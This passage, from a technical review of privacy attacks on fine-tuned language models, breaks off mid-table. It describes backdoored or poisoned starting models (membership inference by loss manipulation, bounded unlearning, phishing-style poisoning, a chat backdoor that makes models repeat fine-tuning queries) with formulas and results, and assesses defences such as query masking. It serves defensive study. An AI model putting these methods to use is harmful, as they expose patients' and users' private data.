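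Releasing a masked dataset can be dangerous even if the masking is perfect and no secrets remain, because the owner may later train a model on the unmasked originals. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against releasing sanitised text unless its owner can ensure that no future training will include the sensitive details. A hospital that can't ensure this could at least avoid fine-tuning a stranger's model on the originals.

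### Weight decay and deduplication

Weight decay, an ordinary precaution against overfitting that pulls weights towards zero during training, did little to stop the membership attack. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA on Enron with an unusually high decay factor of 0.5, the attack's AUC was 92.7% from the tampered starting point, compared with 93.8% without weight decay. With the same decay factor, the AUC from the benign starting point was 73.5%.

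The tampered model also showed little sign of overfitting. Its perplexity was 16.6 on the training emails and 17.1 on held-out ones, so a user who compared training and validation performance would have found nothing alarming.

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times. Liu and colleagues removed repeated sequences of either 40 or 10 tokens from the victim's PTB data. Removing more made the original records harder to recognise. But even after the heavier deduplication, the tampered model leaked more than a benign model fine-tuned on the full data. The victim's model also predicted held-out text less well.

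Heavier deduplication made membership inference easier if the attacker could guess what the deduplicated records looked like. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because less data remained and the remaining fragments were more unusual. They treat it as a special case, since a real attacker would rarely know exactly which passages the victim had cut.

Dropout might do better, but it has yet to be tested against a tampered starting model. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He et al., 2025) tested defences for LoRA models fine-tuned from official, untampered releases. Dropout and excluding certain layers from fine-tuning reduced membership inference while keeping the models useful, but weight decay didn't.

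### From GPT-2 to current models

The largest model in the PreCurious experiments has 774 million weights, but organisations now fine-tune models with many billions. Research on untampered models gives some idea of what would change at that scale.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, introduced a stronger attack that looks only at the tokens a fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. At these positions, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token for members even if the model still prefers another. The attacker compares the probabilities with those of the public pretrained model, and needs no auxiliary data. On news articles, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found these shares of members:

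| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

With full fine-tuning, an attacker now hardly needs PreCurious, because an untampered model leaks nearly everything. This leakage took only three epochs, compared with twenty in most of the PreCurious experiments. Liu and colleagues (2024) used a weaker attack for their benign baseline, so their results may overstate how much tampering would add today.

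A tampered starting point could still matter for fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA protected Llama-2 less than it protected GPT-2, but the attack on Llama-2 still missed more than four fifths of the members. Ran and colleagues likewise got AUCs of 72% to 78% on Llama-2 with LoRA, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to improve. However, Llama-2 was trained on far more text than GPT-2 and probably models most domains better before any warm-up, so the attacker's extra training might make less difference.

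The attacker's need for loss values is a more immediate obstacle. Ran and colleagues point out that current inference services, including OpenAI's and Hugging Face's, don't return the internal values that such attacks require. A hospital whose own API returned only text would block the membership attack as Liu and colleagues describe it, and the ranking step in their extraction attack. But if the hospital published the fine-tuned model, anyone could calculate the loss.

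PreCurious also deals with plain text, as *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) notes, whereas developers fine-tune chat models on pairs of queries and answers. The attack applies unchanged to the hospital's archive of notes, but extracting the questions that its doctors put to a chatbot would require a different attack.

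## Poisoning aimed at records the attacker partly knows

An attacker who already knows something about particular records can aim more precisely than PreCurious allows. Published attacks cover three cases. The attacker may have a full copy of a patient note and want to know whether a certain clinic trained on it, may have only the note's first lines and want the rest, or may know only that the notes describe a patient and then give a phone number. All three attacks need only black-box access to the fine-tuned model, though the first needs scores as well as text.

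### Changing the loss on candidate records

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker holds complete candidate records and wants to know which of them the victim will train on. This is membership inference, so even a perfect attack reveals no text that the attacker didn't already have. Their paper has the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, as Feng and Tramèr's.

Before release, the attacker trains a benign model further with two aims. One is to keep the loss low on ordinary data, so that the model stays useful. The other is to give the candidates an abnormal loss. Wen and colleagues first tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that people often turn into an image classifier. The attacker minimises

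$$\frac{\alpha}{|D_{\text{aux}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{aux}}} \mathcal{L}(x;\theta) \;-\; \frac{1-\alpha}{|D_{\text{target}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{target}}} \mathcal{L}(x;\theta),$$

where $D_{\text{target}}$ holds the candidates, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary dataset that doesn't overlap with them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the loss on the candidates up.

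Suppose poisoning raises the model's loss on each candidate record from 1 to 6. Fine-tuning might then lower the loss to 0.5 for candidates in the training set but only to 4 for the others. Without poisoning, the two losses might have been 0.5 and 0.8, which are much harder to tell apart.

This didn't work well on language models, so for those Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, which makes the model memorise all the candidates. Fine-tuning then reinforces the candidates in the training set, while the model gradually forgets the others and their loss rises. It isn't clear why the two kinds of model need opposite signs. The first version of the paper suggested that language models have difficulty reaching a very high loss, but the final version leaves the question open.

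The table gives the share of members the attacker found at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the AUC.

| Model and candidate records | Members found, benign → tampered | AUC, benign → tampered |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.6% → 13.1% | 51.1% → 68.0% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 photographs | 5.9% → 16.4% | 61.2% → 74.8% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% → 50.3% | 74.4% → 93.2% |
| GPT-Neo, invented contact details | 24.2% → 96.3% | 87.4% → 99.8% |
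| GPT-Neo, ai4Privacy personal details | 4.9% → 87.4% | 86.0% → 99.5% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented diagnoses | 56.0% → 91.0% | 91.6% → 98.0% |

For the photographs, the attacker also trained 16 models of their own to learn how the loss on a record differs between models that trained on it and models that didn't. The attacks on language models used only the loss.

The last row is closest to the hospital's case. ClinicalBERT is a language model trained on clinical notes, and the victim fine-tuned it on MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records. The experimenters added canaries that each linked an invented patient to a rare disease. Tampering made less difference here than in the other language tests because the untampered model already revealed more than half the members. The first version reported that baseline as 2.4%, which made the tampering look much more powerful.

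In the GPT-Neo tests, each canary appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, whereas most patient notes would appear once. It is also unclear from the main description of the tests which canaries served as non-members. The attack's definition takes both members and non-members from the candidate list. If the non-members in the tests came from elsewhere, the attacker's own training would have separated them from the members before the victim fine-tuned the model.

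The attack also found 66.4% of the canaries that were in the fine-tuning data but not on the attacker's list (the paper misprints this as 0.664%). This suggests that the effect is real, because direct training on the candidates can't explain it. The poisoning probably also works like the warm-up in PreCurious.

The tampering would be hard to notice from the model's performance. ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning was 74.8% starting from the tampered model and 74.9% starting from the benign one, and GPT-Neo's loss on held-out text was the same from both. The tampered ClinicalBERT predicted held-out hospital notes better than the benign one, both before and after fine-tuning.

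The victim's choices affected the attack more. These are the results for the ai4Privacy details:

| What the victim does | Members found, benign → tampered |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% → 87.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with noise added to the word vectors | 4.8% → 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% → 32.6% |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 8 bits per weight | 1.8% → 6.5% |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 1.6% → 4.9% |
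| Full fine-tuning, finished model compressed to 8 bits | 4.9% → 69.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, finished model compressed to 4 bits | 4.5% → 15.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, API returns only the five likeliest tokens | 2.8% → 44.8% |

A hospital with one graphics card might well use QLoRA, which compresses the model to 4 bits and trains LoRA matrices on top. This would have blocked most of the attack. But the GPT-Neo model in these tests has only 125 million weights, and LoRA protects larger models less. Compressing the finished model to 4 bits raised its loss from 3.19 to 3.58, a noticeable drop in quality. Restricting the API to five probabilities per token made the attack about half as effective.

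Long fine-tuning didn't remove the effect. Wen and colleagues still found a large share of the members after 20,000 training steps. A longer list of candidates made the attack more accurate.

### Unlearning corrupted copies

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, designed an attack that can also recover text. It uses machine unlearning, a technique that developers normally use to make a model forget certain data by raising its loss on them. The attacker applies it to corrupted copies of the records they care about. In their notation, slightly changed, the attacker seeks weights $\theta$ that solve

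$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; D'_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(\theta; D^*) \le c,$$

where $D'_c$ holds the corrupted copies, $D^*$ is a set of ordinary passages and $c$ is the highest loss on those passages that the attacker will accept. In practice, the attacker starts from a benign model and moves the weights along the gradient instead of against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D'_c).$$

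Without the limit $c$, the model would soon produce nonsense and nobody would fine-tune it. Rashid and colleagues therefore call the method bounded unlearning, and they used 500 Wikipedia passages to check the limit.

Raising a model's loss on damaged copies of a record makes it more likely to memorise the original. The idea comes from data augmentation, a standard precaution against overfitting. A developer trains the model on each record together with slightly altered versions of it, so that the model learns what the versions have in common and not the exact wording of one. The attacker does the reverse by making the altered versions unlikely in advance. When the victim then trains on the original, the model can't lower its loss by learning something that fits all the versions, so it has to learn the exact text.

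Experiments support this explanation. The loss on members fell further when fine-tuning started from the tampered model than from a benign one, and the gap between members and non-members grew. When Rashid and colleagues altered the characters of each text, the attack worked best at 30% noise and weakened at higher levels, presumably because the copies no longer resembled the originals.

For membership inference, the attacker has whole candidate records and corrupts some of their letters or words. For extraction, the attacker knows only the opening of each record, by default the first 20% of its text. The attacker adds a false ending of 15 to 20 tokens, either random words or whatever the benign model would write next, and makes the model unlearn the combined text. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the attacker submits each opening and collects the continuation. This requires only text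 output from the API.

Suppose a note begins "Mr Hall asked us to ring him back on", and a benign model would continue with "Monday". Unlearning makes "Monday" less likely. Fine-tuning then teaches the model the true continuation, a phone number, which now competes with a less likely alternative. This would explain why the model's own endings worked better as poison than random words, which were already unlikely.

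Rashid and colleagues tested the extraction attack on news abstracts and on personal details from the ai4Privacy collection, which they mixed into Wikipedia text. The counts below are out of 500 records of each kind. "Tampered" means the attacker used the model's own endings.

| Model and fine-tuning method | News, benign | News, tampered | Personal details, benign | Personal details, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
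| Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B, full fine-tuning | 79 | 120 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA with 4-bit compression | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Random endings produced 124 reconstructions on news with Llama-2 and full fine-tuning, and 15 on personal details.

With full fine-tuning, tampering nearly doubled the number of news abstracts recovered and quadrupled the number of personal records, though only to 32 out of 500 (6.4%). The gains under LoRA are large as ratios but rest on very few records. Some of the news articles may also have been in Llama-2's original pretraining data, which would make their endings easier to recover regardless of the victim's fine-tuning. That would inflate the news counts both with and without tampering, so the difference of 84 is more informative than the total of 177.

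The counts depend on how the attacker has the model generate text. Rashid and colleagues used beam search by default, keeping the five best partial continuations at each step, but an API might not offer this. When the model instead picked the most likely token at each step, they recovered 111 news abstracts from the tampered model and 46 from the benign one.

Tampering also improved membership inference. With full fine-tuning on the personal details, comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the public pretrained model's gave an AUC of 84.8% when fine-tuning started from the benign model and about 95.7% when it started from the tampered one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of members found rose from 19.2% to 61.6%. With LoRA, it rose only from 7.4% to 10.6%.

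Rashid and colleagues call the effect on the model's quality negligible, which is fair for the news data but less so for the other dataset. There, full fine-tuning gave Llama-2 a perplexity of about 11.0 when it started from the tampered model and 9.15 when it started from the benign one. A victim who compared the two would probably notice that the first is about a fifth higher.

### Which of the two attacks is stronger

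In an extended version of their paper, Rashid and colleagues compared their membership attack with the one by Wen and colleagues, on Llama-2 and the news abstracts. Wen and colleagues' attack reached an AUC of 76.6%, lower than the 79.5% of a simple loss-based attack on an untampered model. Rashid and colleagues' variants reached between 84.7% and 88.5%. They argue that Wen and colleagues' attack does worse because it lowers the loss on every candidate, which makes the model overfit to non-members as well as members and keeps the gap between the groups small.

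The researchers ran the rival method themselves but don't report the settings they used. They also tested it under different conditions from those in which it had done well. The method relies on the model forgetting candidates that the victim doesn't train on. This takes time, and the victim here trained on 20,000 short texts for at most five epochs. In the original GPT-Neo tests, each canary appeared ten times and consisted of personal details, not news. The comparison shows that lowering the loss on candidates doesn't always help the attacker, but it can't establish which attack is better for finding patient records.

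### Teaching a model to memorise secrets

Both attacks so far require exact text from particular records before the model's release. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, assume that the attacker knows only roughly what kind of text will surround a secret. Their attack has three phases:

1. The attacker adds a few dozen short, ordinary-looking texts to the model's training data. Each describes a person or an everyday situation and ends with a type of personal detail, such as a card number, and made-up digits.
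2. The victim fine-tunes the model on private data that contains a real secret in a similar setting. The attacker controls nothing in this phase.
3. The attacker prompts the finished model with text like that before the secret and reads the digits it generates.

The poisoned texts, which contain nothing about the victim, are meant to make the model attend to digits in such a position, so that it memorises the real ones after one or two exposures. At first the model sometimes memorised the fake digits instead, and adding more poison then made the attack less effective. Panda and colleagues largely prevented this by stating in the texts that the fake number was not the person's real one.

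The main experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, in the version with 2.8 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on the Enron emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that appeared twice. An attack succeeded only if the model produced all twelve digits. Panda and colleagues trained at least 100 models for each setting and counted how often this happened:

| What the attacker knows when writing the poison | Approximate success rate |
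|---|---|
| Nothing about the text around the secret | 10–15% |
| That the secret follows a short biography | up to 40% |
| The exact text before the secret | 67% |

The poison in the second row included a biography of Alexander Hamilton, who has little in common with an Enron employee. The attack never succeeded without poison, and a random guess would be right once in a trillion attempts. Larger models and models pretrained for longer leaked more. For 21-digit secrets, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when the secret appeared once, but nearly 20% of the time when it appeared twice.

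When querying the model, the attacker doesn't need the exact text before the secret either. Changing details in the prompt, such as the name, job and street, made the attack more successful, with rates of up to about 80%. The model had apparently learned to associate the number with a kind of biography rather than one fixed sequence of words. The attacker still has to know the biography's template.

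These rates overstate the attack's threat to pretrained models, because most experiments inserted the poison during fine-tuning, shortly before the secret. An attacker who can only post documents on the web cannot control how much clean text the model trains on between the poison and the secret. Panda and colleagues simulated this case by inserting 50 poisoned texts, then training on 10,000 batches of clean Wikipedia text before the secret appeared. The success rate was about 30% when they inserted the poison a third of the way through pretraining, and almost 10% when they inserted it after pretraining had finished. They also report some success after 100,000 clean batches.

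But in that test the text before the fake digits was the same as the text before the real secret, so the attacker had the strongest possible knowledge. When the poison consisted of random sentences, even a short delay made the model forget what it had learned. The paper shows that vague knowledge is enough and that poison can survive a long delay, but it does not show that poison based on vague knowledge can survive a long delay. The simulation also put the poisoned texts into consecutive batches, whereas a web crawl would scatter them among millions of other documents.

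A malicious supplier has an easier task than someone who poisons the web. The supplier can train on the poisoned texts last and then release the model, so that the victim's fine-tuning directly follows the poisoning. This is close to the conditions of the main experiments. The supplier also wouldn't have to hide the poisoned texts.

The model can also forget the secret itself. In most experiments, the attacker could query the model after every training step, which a real attacker can't do. When the attacker had to wait, the success rate stayed high for several hundred steps and fell to zero after 1,000. In a test with ten secrets, an attacker who knew the surrounding text almost exactly recovered at least one secret more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, but none after 10,000.

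How much this protects a victim depends on dataset size. With the paper's batch size of 64, a hospital with 10,000 notes trains on all of them in 157 steps, so every note is still recent when training ends. A hospital that trained once on a million notes would take more than 15,000 steps, and the model would probably have forgotten most of the secrets in the notes it saw early on.

Panda and colleagues didn't test any defences beyond checking that the attack works when every poisoned text is different and deduplication has nothing to remove. They suggest that a victim could plant dummy secrets for the attacker to extract in place of real ones.

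In a later attack, described in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a "phishing" model that makes private data easier to extract once the victim has merged it with their own model.

### How much of an extraction is new

Poisoning can still help an attacker who doesn't know the exact record in advance. In the ai4Privacy test by Wen and colleagues, records that weren't on the attacker's list showed about three quarters of the gain seen for listed records. That gain came from training on similar records, which the attacker could have invented.

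Membership inference gives the attacker a yes-or-no answer about whether each record was in the training data, but the attacker can't always rely on it. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate notes and the hospital trained on ten of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack on the tampered model would correctly flag about nine notes and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half the flagged notes would be wrong. If the hospital had started from an untampered model, the attack would flag about ten wrong notes and probably no right ones.

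Rashid and colleagues recover text the attacker lacked, but the number of reconstructions overstates how much. They varied the share of each record that the attacker knew, using Llama-2 with full fine-tuning. The more the attacker knew, the more records they completed, but each completed record then contained less new text. If all records are about equally long, one can multiply the number of reconstructions by the unknown share to get the amount of new text, measured in whole records:

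| Share of the record already known | News abstracts completed | New text, in whole records | Personal records completed | New text, in whole records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 86 | 11 | 10 |
| 20% | 177 | 142 | 32 | 26 |
| 30% | 208 | 146 | 51 | 36 |
| 40% | 259 | 155 | 57 | 34 |
| 50% | 326 | 163 | 72 | 36 |

When the share of each news abstract that the attacker already knows rises from 20% to 50%, the number of completed abstracts rises by 84%, but the amount of new text recovered rises by only 15%. For personal records, the amount of new text stops growing at 30%. An attacker therefore needs to know a certain amount of each record for the model to continue it correctly, and beyond that, most of the apparent improvement comes from having less to recover. Rashid and colleagues give no counts for an untampered model at the other lengths, so it isn't known whether tampering matters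 more or less as the attacker's knowledge grows.

Repeating personal records in the fine-tuning data helped the attacker much more than prior knowledge of them did. Given the first fifth of each record's text, the attacker completed 402 of the 500 personal records when each appeared ten times, compared with 32 when each appeared once. A hospital whose system copies a patient's contact details into every letter would therefore be much more exposed than the figure of 32 suggests.

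The location of the sensitive detail also matters. If every note starts with the patient's name and date of birth, an attacker who knows the first fifth already has those and gains the diagnosis. If the notes start with a standard letterhead, the attacker can learn the first fifth without effort, but it is the same for every patient and so doesn't identify which note the model should continue.

In the experiments by Panda and colleagues, the attacker knows almost nothing about the secrets in advance. A random 12-digit number contains about 40 bits of information, and the poison reveals none of them. A 10% success rate is more serious than it sounds because the attacker can discard most wrong card numbers, which contain a check digit that exposes most errors.

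The attacks also differ in which records they can target. Wen and colleagues' candidates and Rashid and colleagues' openings have to exist before the attacker releases the model. This rules out a note that a doctor writes a year later, unless its opening follows a template or it resembles the candidates closely enough to be exposed by the wider leakage. An attacker who knows only the form of the notes can target patients who haven't yet come to the hospital.

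## Teaching a chat model to repeat its fine-tuning queries

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, describes an attack that requires even less prior knowledge. The attacker starts with no candidate records, openings or template, and sees only the text that the fine-tuned model returns.

The target is a chat model that the victim fine-tunes on pairs of queries (what a user types) and answers (what the model should reply). Suppose the hospital collects 5,000 questions that its doctors typed into a trial chatbot, has specialists answer them, and fine-tunes a downloaded model on the pairs. The attacker wants the questions, many of which will describe a patient.

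The queries are also more valuable commercially than the answers, because anyone with a query can get an answer from a strong model. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, point out that the attacker can even send the stolen queries to the victim's own model and train another model on the resulting pairs.

### From the secret instruction to the stolen query

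The attacker supplies the model and carries out the last stage of its chat training, using their own collection of queries and answers. About half the training examples are ordinary. In most of the others, the user's turn contains a secret instruction and a single word, such as "What", and the correct reply is a query from the collection that begins with that word. The remaining examples teach the model to refuse with a fixed apology when no query in the collection begins with the given word. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary examples, 4,432 of repeating and 400 of refusing.

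The victim then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on the private pairs. The attacker has no part in this.

Once the victim's service is running, the attacker sends the secret instruction with one opening word at a time and collects many replies for each word. The words come from public collections of chat queries. This is practical because people start their requests with a limited set of words. For example, 50,000 queries from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, have only 797 different first words. Zhang and colleagues compiled a full list of 1,386 words, of which the 15 most common account for 55% of all openings.

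Some of these words won't begin any of the victim's queries, and the model may then invent one. The attacker filters out such words with a score. If $f_w$ is the share of replies to the word $w$ that are refusals, and $m_w$ is the share taken up by the single most frequent reply, then

$$\text{score}(w) = \alpha\,(1 - f_w) + (1 - \alpha)\, m_w.$$

A model tends to repeat a memorised query, so repetition suggests that a query is real. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and kept words that scored above 0.6. With those values, the attacker keeps a word if $m_w$ is more than 1.5 times $f_w$. Suppose 2,000 replies to "What" include 100 refusals and 200 copies of one question about warfarin. Then $f_w$ is 5% and $m_w$ is 10%, so the attacker keeps the word. With 200 refusals, $f_w$ would also be 10%, and the attacker would drop the word.

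In a test with 100 real opening words and 100 false ones, the attacker correctly classified 79% on one dataset using the tampered Qwen2.5-7B model, compared with 55% using an untampered model. Accuracy was usually above 90% for the most common words, which matter most.

### Why the habit carries over to new data

The puzzling part is that the supplier trains the model to repeat the supplier's queries, and it later repeats the hospital's.

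A chat model's training text contains markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. If the training loss covers the whole conversation, the model learns to predict the user's turns as well as the assistant's. Callers normally can't use an API to generate user turns, because the API has the model write only the assistant's.

After the supplier trains it on thousands of examples, the model responds to the secret instruction by writing, in the assistant's turn, the sort of text it would predict in the user's turn. When the victim's fine-tuning changes those predictions, the replies to the secret instruction also change.

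Zhang and colleagues support this explanation by comparing which words follow "Please". In the user's turn, a fine-tuned model had learned to continue with "give" 30% of the time, "provide" 16% and "summarize" 14%. Given the secret instruction, the tampered model produced these words 32%, 17% and 9% of the time. An untampered model produced "give" 42% of the time, "tell" next most often, and "provide" only 6%. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without tampering and 0.11 with it. They report the same pattern for several other openings.

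An attacker who has the weights doesn't need the backdoor to extract fine-tuning data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models, when prompted with the marker that opens a user's turn, produced text very close to their own chat training data. That method requires control over the markers, which services built on closed models don't normally allow. The backdoor is therefore most useful against a hospital that keeps its weights private, which is otherwise a sensible precaution.

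### The reinforcement-learning version

The supplier can add a second stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each reply $r$, the supplier finds the query $x$ in their own collection that shares the longest opening with it. If $p$ is that shared opening and $|\cdot|$ means length in tokens, then

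$$\text{reward}(r) = \frac{2|p|}{|x| + |r|}.$$

Suppose the query is "What is the safe dose of ibuprofen for a child", and the model writes "What is the safe dose of paracetamol daily". If each word is one token, the query has 10 tokens, the reply has 8, and they share the first 6. The reward is $12/18$, or about 0.67, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

The reward is harsh on early mistakes. If the model had written "What was the safe dose of ibuprofen for a child", nine of the ten words would be right, but the shared opening would be one word long and the reward only 0.1. This makes sense for the attacker, because most failed copies go wrong near the beginning. Once the first few words are right, the model usually has little doubt about the rest. (For words that begin no query, the reward is 1 for the fixed apology and 0 for anything else.)

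An attacker could skip the extra stage and lose little, because its effect was inconsistent. For Llama3.1-8B, it raised the best-of-ten score from 67.3% to 77.9% on the finance data described below, but lowered it from 81.5% to 73.2% on the general data.

### What the attack recovered

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama3.2 at 3 billion and Llama3.1 at 8 billion. The supplier's collection was 5,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public set of general instructions. The victim fine-tuned for five epochs on 5,000 samples from either Dolly, another general set, or Finance, which mixes general instructions with questions about money. None of the Dolly queries and only 0.28% of the Finance queries were in the supplier's collection, so the model can't have scored well by repeating the supplier's queries.

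They report three measures that are easy to confuse. The mean match ratio is the average score of ten replies for each opening word, calculated with the reward formula above but comparing the replies with the victim's queries. The best-of-ten ratio counts only the closest of the ten replies. The query extraction ratio is the share of the victim's queries that the attacker recovered word for word at least once.

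The table compares untampered models with models that had the backdoor but no reinforcement learning. The attacker used the same secret instruction on both.

| Model | Dolly, mean | Dolly, best of ten | Finance, mean | Finance, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.6% → 25.3% | 23.5% → 49.4% | 8.9% → 20.3% | 19.4% → 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% → 29.8% | 27.4% → 63.5% | 18.6% → 40.9% | 31.6% → 71.6% |
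| Llama3.1-8B | 14.4% → 43.3% | 29.8% → 81.5% | 19.5% → 37.6% | 28.5% → 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7% → 49.2% | 33.0% → 81.3% | 23.7% → 47.6% | 38.2% → 76.5% |

The backdoor at least doubled nearly every figure, and the 3-billion-parameter model leaked the least. Neither ratio measures how many records were stolen, because both give a word that begins only one query the same weight as a common one like "What". A real attacker also can't tell which of ten replies is best.

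The share of queries recovered in full is more informative. The attacker recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries (about 1,980) from 15,000 Qwen2.5-7B replies, or one new query for every seven or eight requests. The attacker recovered far fewer from an untampered model, though the paper gives two different figures, 5.0% and 9.1%.

A victim who tested the model on ordinary tasks would find nothing wrong. The tampered models scored within about a point of their untampered counterparts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and every one of them scored higher than its counterpart on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the quality of replies.

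### The conditions behind 76.3% and 94.9%

The two figures that people are most likely to quote are the best results under two sets of assumptions.

In the more realistic test, the attacker doesn't know how the victim's queries begin. The attacker tries the 50 to 300 most common words on the public list, drops those that fail the scoring check, and collects 2,000 replies for each of the rest. At best, this recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. With only 50 words, the attacker still recovered more than half in many of the tests.

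This takes up to 100,000 replies for 50 words and up to 600,000 for 300 words. At one reply a second, that means about a day to a week of constant requests, all containing the same odd instruction. A hospital that limited each user's requests or read its logs would have a fair chance of noticing.

The public list was also better than a real attacker's might be, since Zhang and colleagues built it partly from Dolly itself. Without Dolly, the 30 commonest words on the list covered 63.6% of the Dolly queries and 44.3% of the Finance ones, and an attacker can't use a word to recover queries that don't start with it. (They also state that the top 50 words cover 96.4% of Finance. It is hard to see how 20 more words could make such a difference.)

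This weakness may not matter much, because the attack also works without opening words. In one variant, the secret instruction contains no opening word and the model can repeat any query. With 15,000 replies, this variant recovered 41.3% of the Dolly queries, slightly more than the standard version. Opening words mainly let the attacker target particular kinds of query, such as those that begin with the code for a table or a web page.

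The 94.9% figure is an upper bound. It comes from Qwen2.5-32B, with an attacker who knows every opening word in the victim's data and how many queries begin with each. The attacker collects 200 replies per query, or a million in total.

Doctors' questions would probably be harder to recover than these. Furukawa and Oprea found that Finance queries average 12 tokens, while a question with a case history might have a hundred or more. They also found that ordinary models write text resembling the Finance queries before any fine-tuning on them, either because such queries are easy to guess or because similar ones appeared in the models' earlier training data. The tampered model has had a lot of training in writing plausible queries, so some of its exact matches may be lucky guesses. A good control would be to give the tampered model the secret instruction before the victim fine-tunes it, but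 the main results don't include this.

Zhang and colleagues also report a test on mathematics problems, which are much less like the supplier's data. Every number in that table is identical to the one for Finance, which looks like a copying error. The attack probably works on mathematics, because the control in their differential privacy experiment gives a mean match ratio of 50.9% for Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 such problems.

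### Loss on queries

The attack depends on one training setting. A victim can compute the loss on the whole conversation,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \text{query}} \log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

or leave out the first sum, which people call masking the queries. The model still uses the query as context for the answer, but training no longer rewards it for predicting the query.

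When Zhang and colleagues masked the queries for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, the mean match ratio fell from 29.8% to 5.2% and the best-of-ten ratio from 63.5% to 14.3%. Both are well below the results for the untampered model trained without masking (13.4% and 27.4%). This suggests that a hospital would be safer fine-tuning a tampered model with masking than an untampered one without it. The result comes from only one model and one dataset, but it is consistent with the mechanism.

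Masking prompt tokens in the loss has almost no downside, and there are other reasons to do it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it because training on the prompt wastes effort and can make a model memorise prompts instead of learning to respond.

Victims may still fail to mask prompts, because their software doesn't do it for them. Zhang and colleagues used version 0.15.1 of TRL, Hugging Face's popular fine-tuning library, which by default computed the loss on all tokens. The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* masks prompts in TRL by adding a separate component. Defaults change between versions and can depend on how the data is formatted, so the hospital needs to check which tokens of a sample record count towards the loss in the version it runs.

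### Whether masking moves the leak to the answers

Masking does not protect secrets in the answers, because the victim still trains the model to predict them. How much such a secret leaks depends on whether it also appears in the query.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, using untampered models and computing the loss only on the answers. In their simplest task, the model learned to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. Some answers ended with a canary, a four-digit code tied to the sender's name and address. In one version the email to be rewritten also included the code, and in another the experimenters had blacked it out.

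The model hardly memorised the code when it was visible in the query, even after many repetitions, because it could get the answer right by copying. If the query didn't show the code, the model had to memorise it to predict it. With Qwen3-1.7B, many codes became recoverable after appearing only four times in the training data.

That second result came from a run in which other canaries appeared up to 64 times. Canaries that appeared twice in that run showed some sign of memorisation, but when every canary appeared only twice, the researchers found no sign of it. A hospital that plants a few canaries to measure leakage could therefore easily get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to its real records.

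An answer that repeats the patient's name from the doctor's question adds little risk for the hospital, but one in which the specialist adds details from the patient's file is much more dangerous. Masking therefore protects the questions well, but the hospital would still need to remove personal details from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to extract only queries, so it remains unknown whether a supplier could train a chat model to repeat its fine-tuning answers in the same way.

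There is also some evidence that masking doesn't fully protect the queries. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who uses a service that learns from its users' conversations, and who contributes about 2% of the fine-tuning data but doesn't supply the model. In some of the attacker's conversations, the user asks for a question on some topic and the response is such a question. This puts questions where answers normally go, which teaches the model a behaviour much like the backdoor.

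Masking reduced near-verbatim theft in all the tests. Even with masking, the attacker's contributions slightly increased such theft in three of four settings, and increased the recovery of questions with a similar meaning in all four. The second result is weaker evidence of theft, because two maths problems of the same type can easily count as similar in meaning. But a hospital that collects training data from outsiders can be exposed to this theft even if its starting model is clean.

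### Asking the model directly

A victim who suspects a backdoor might simply ask the fine-tuned model, in plain words, to repeat a query from its training. The victim has the data and can count the exact matches. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly:

| Starting model | Queries recovered with the attacker's instruction | Queries recovered with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
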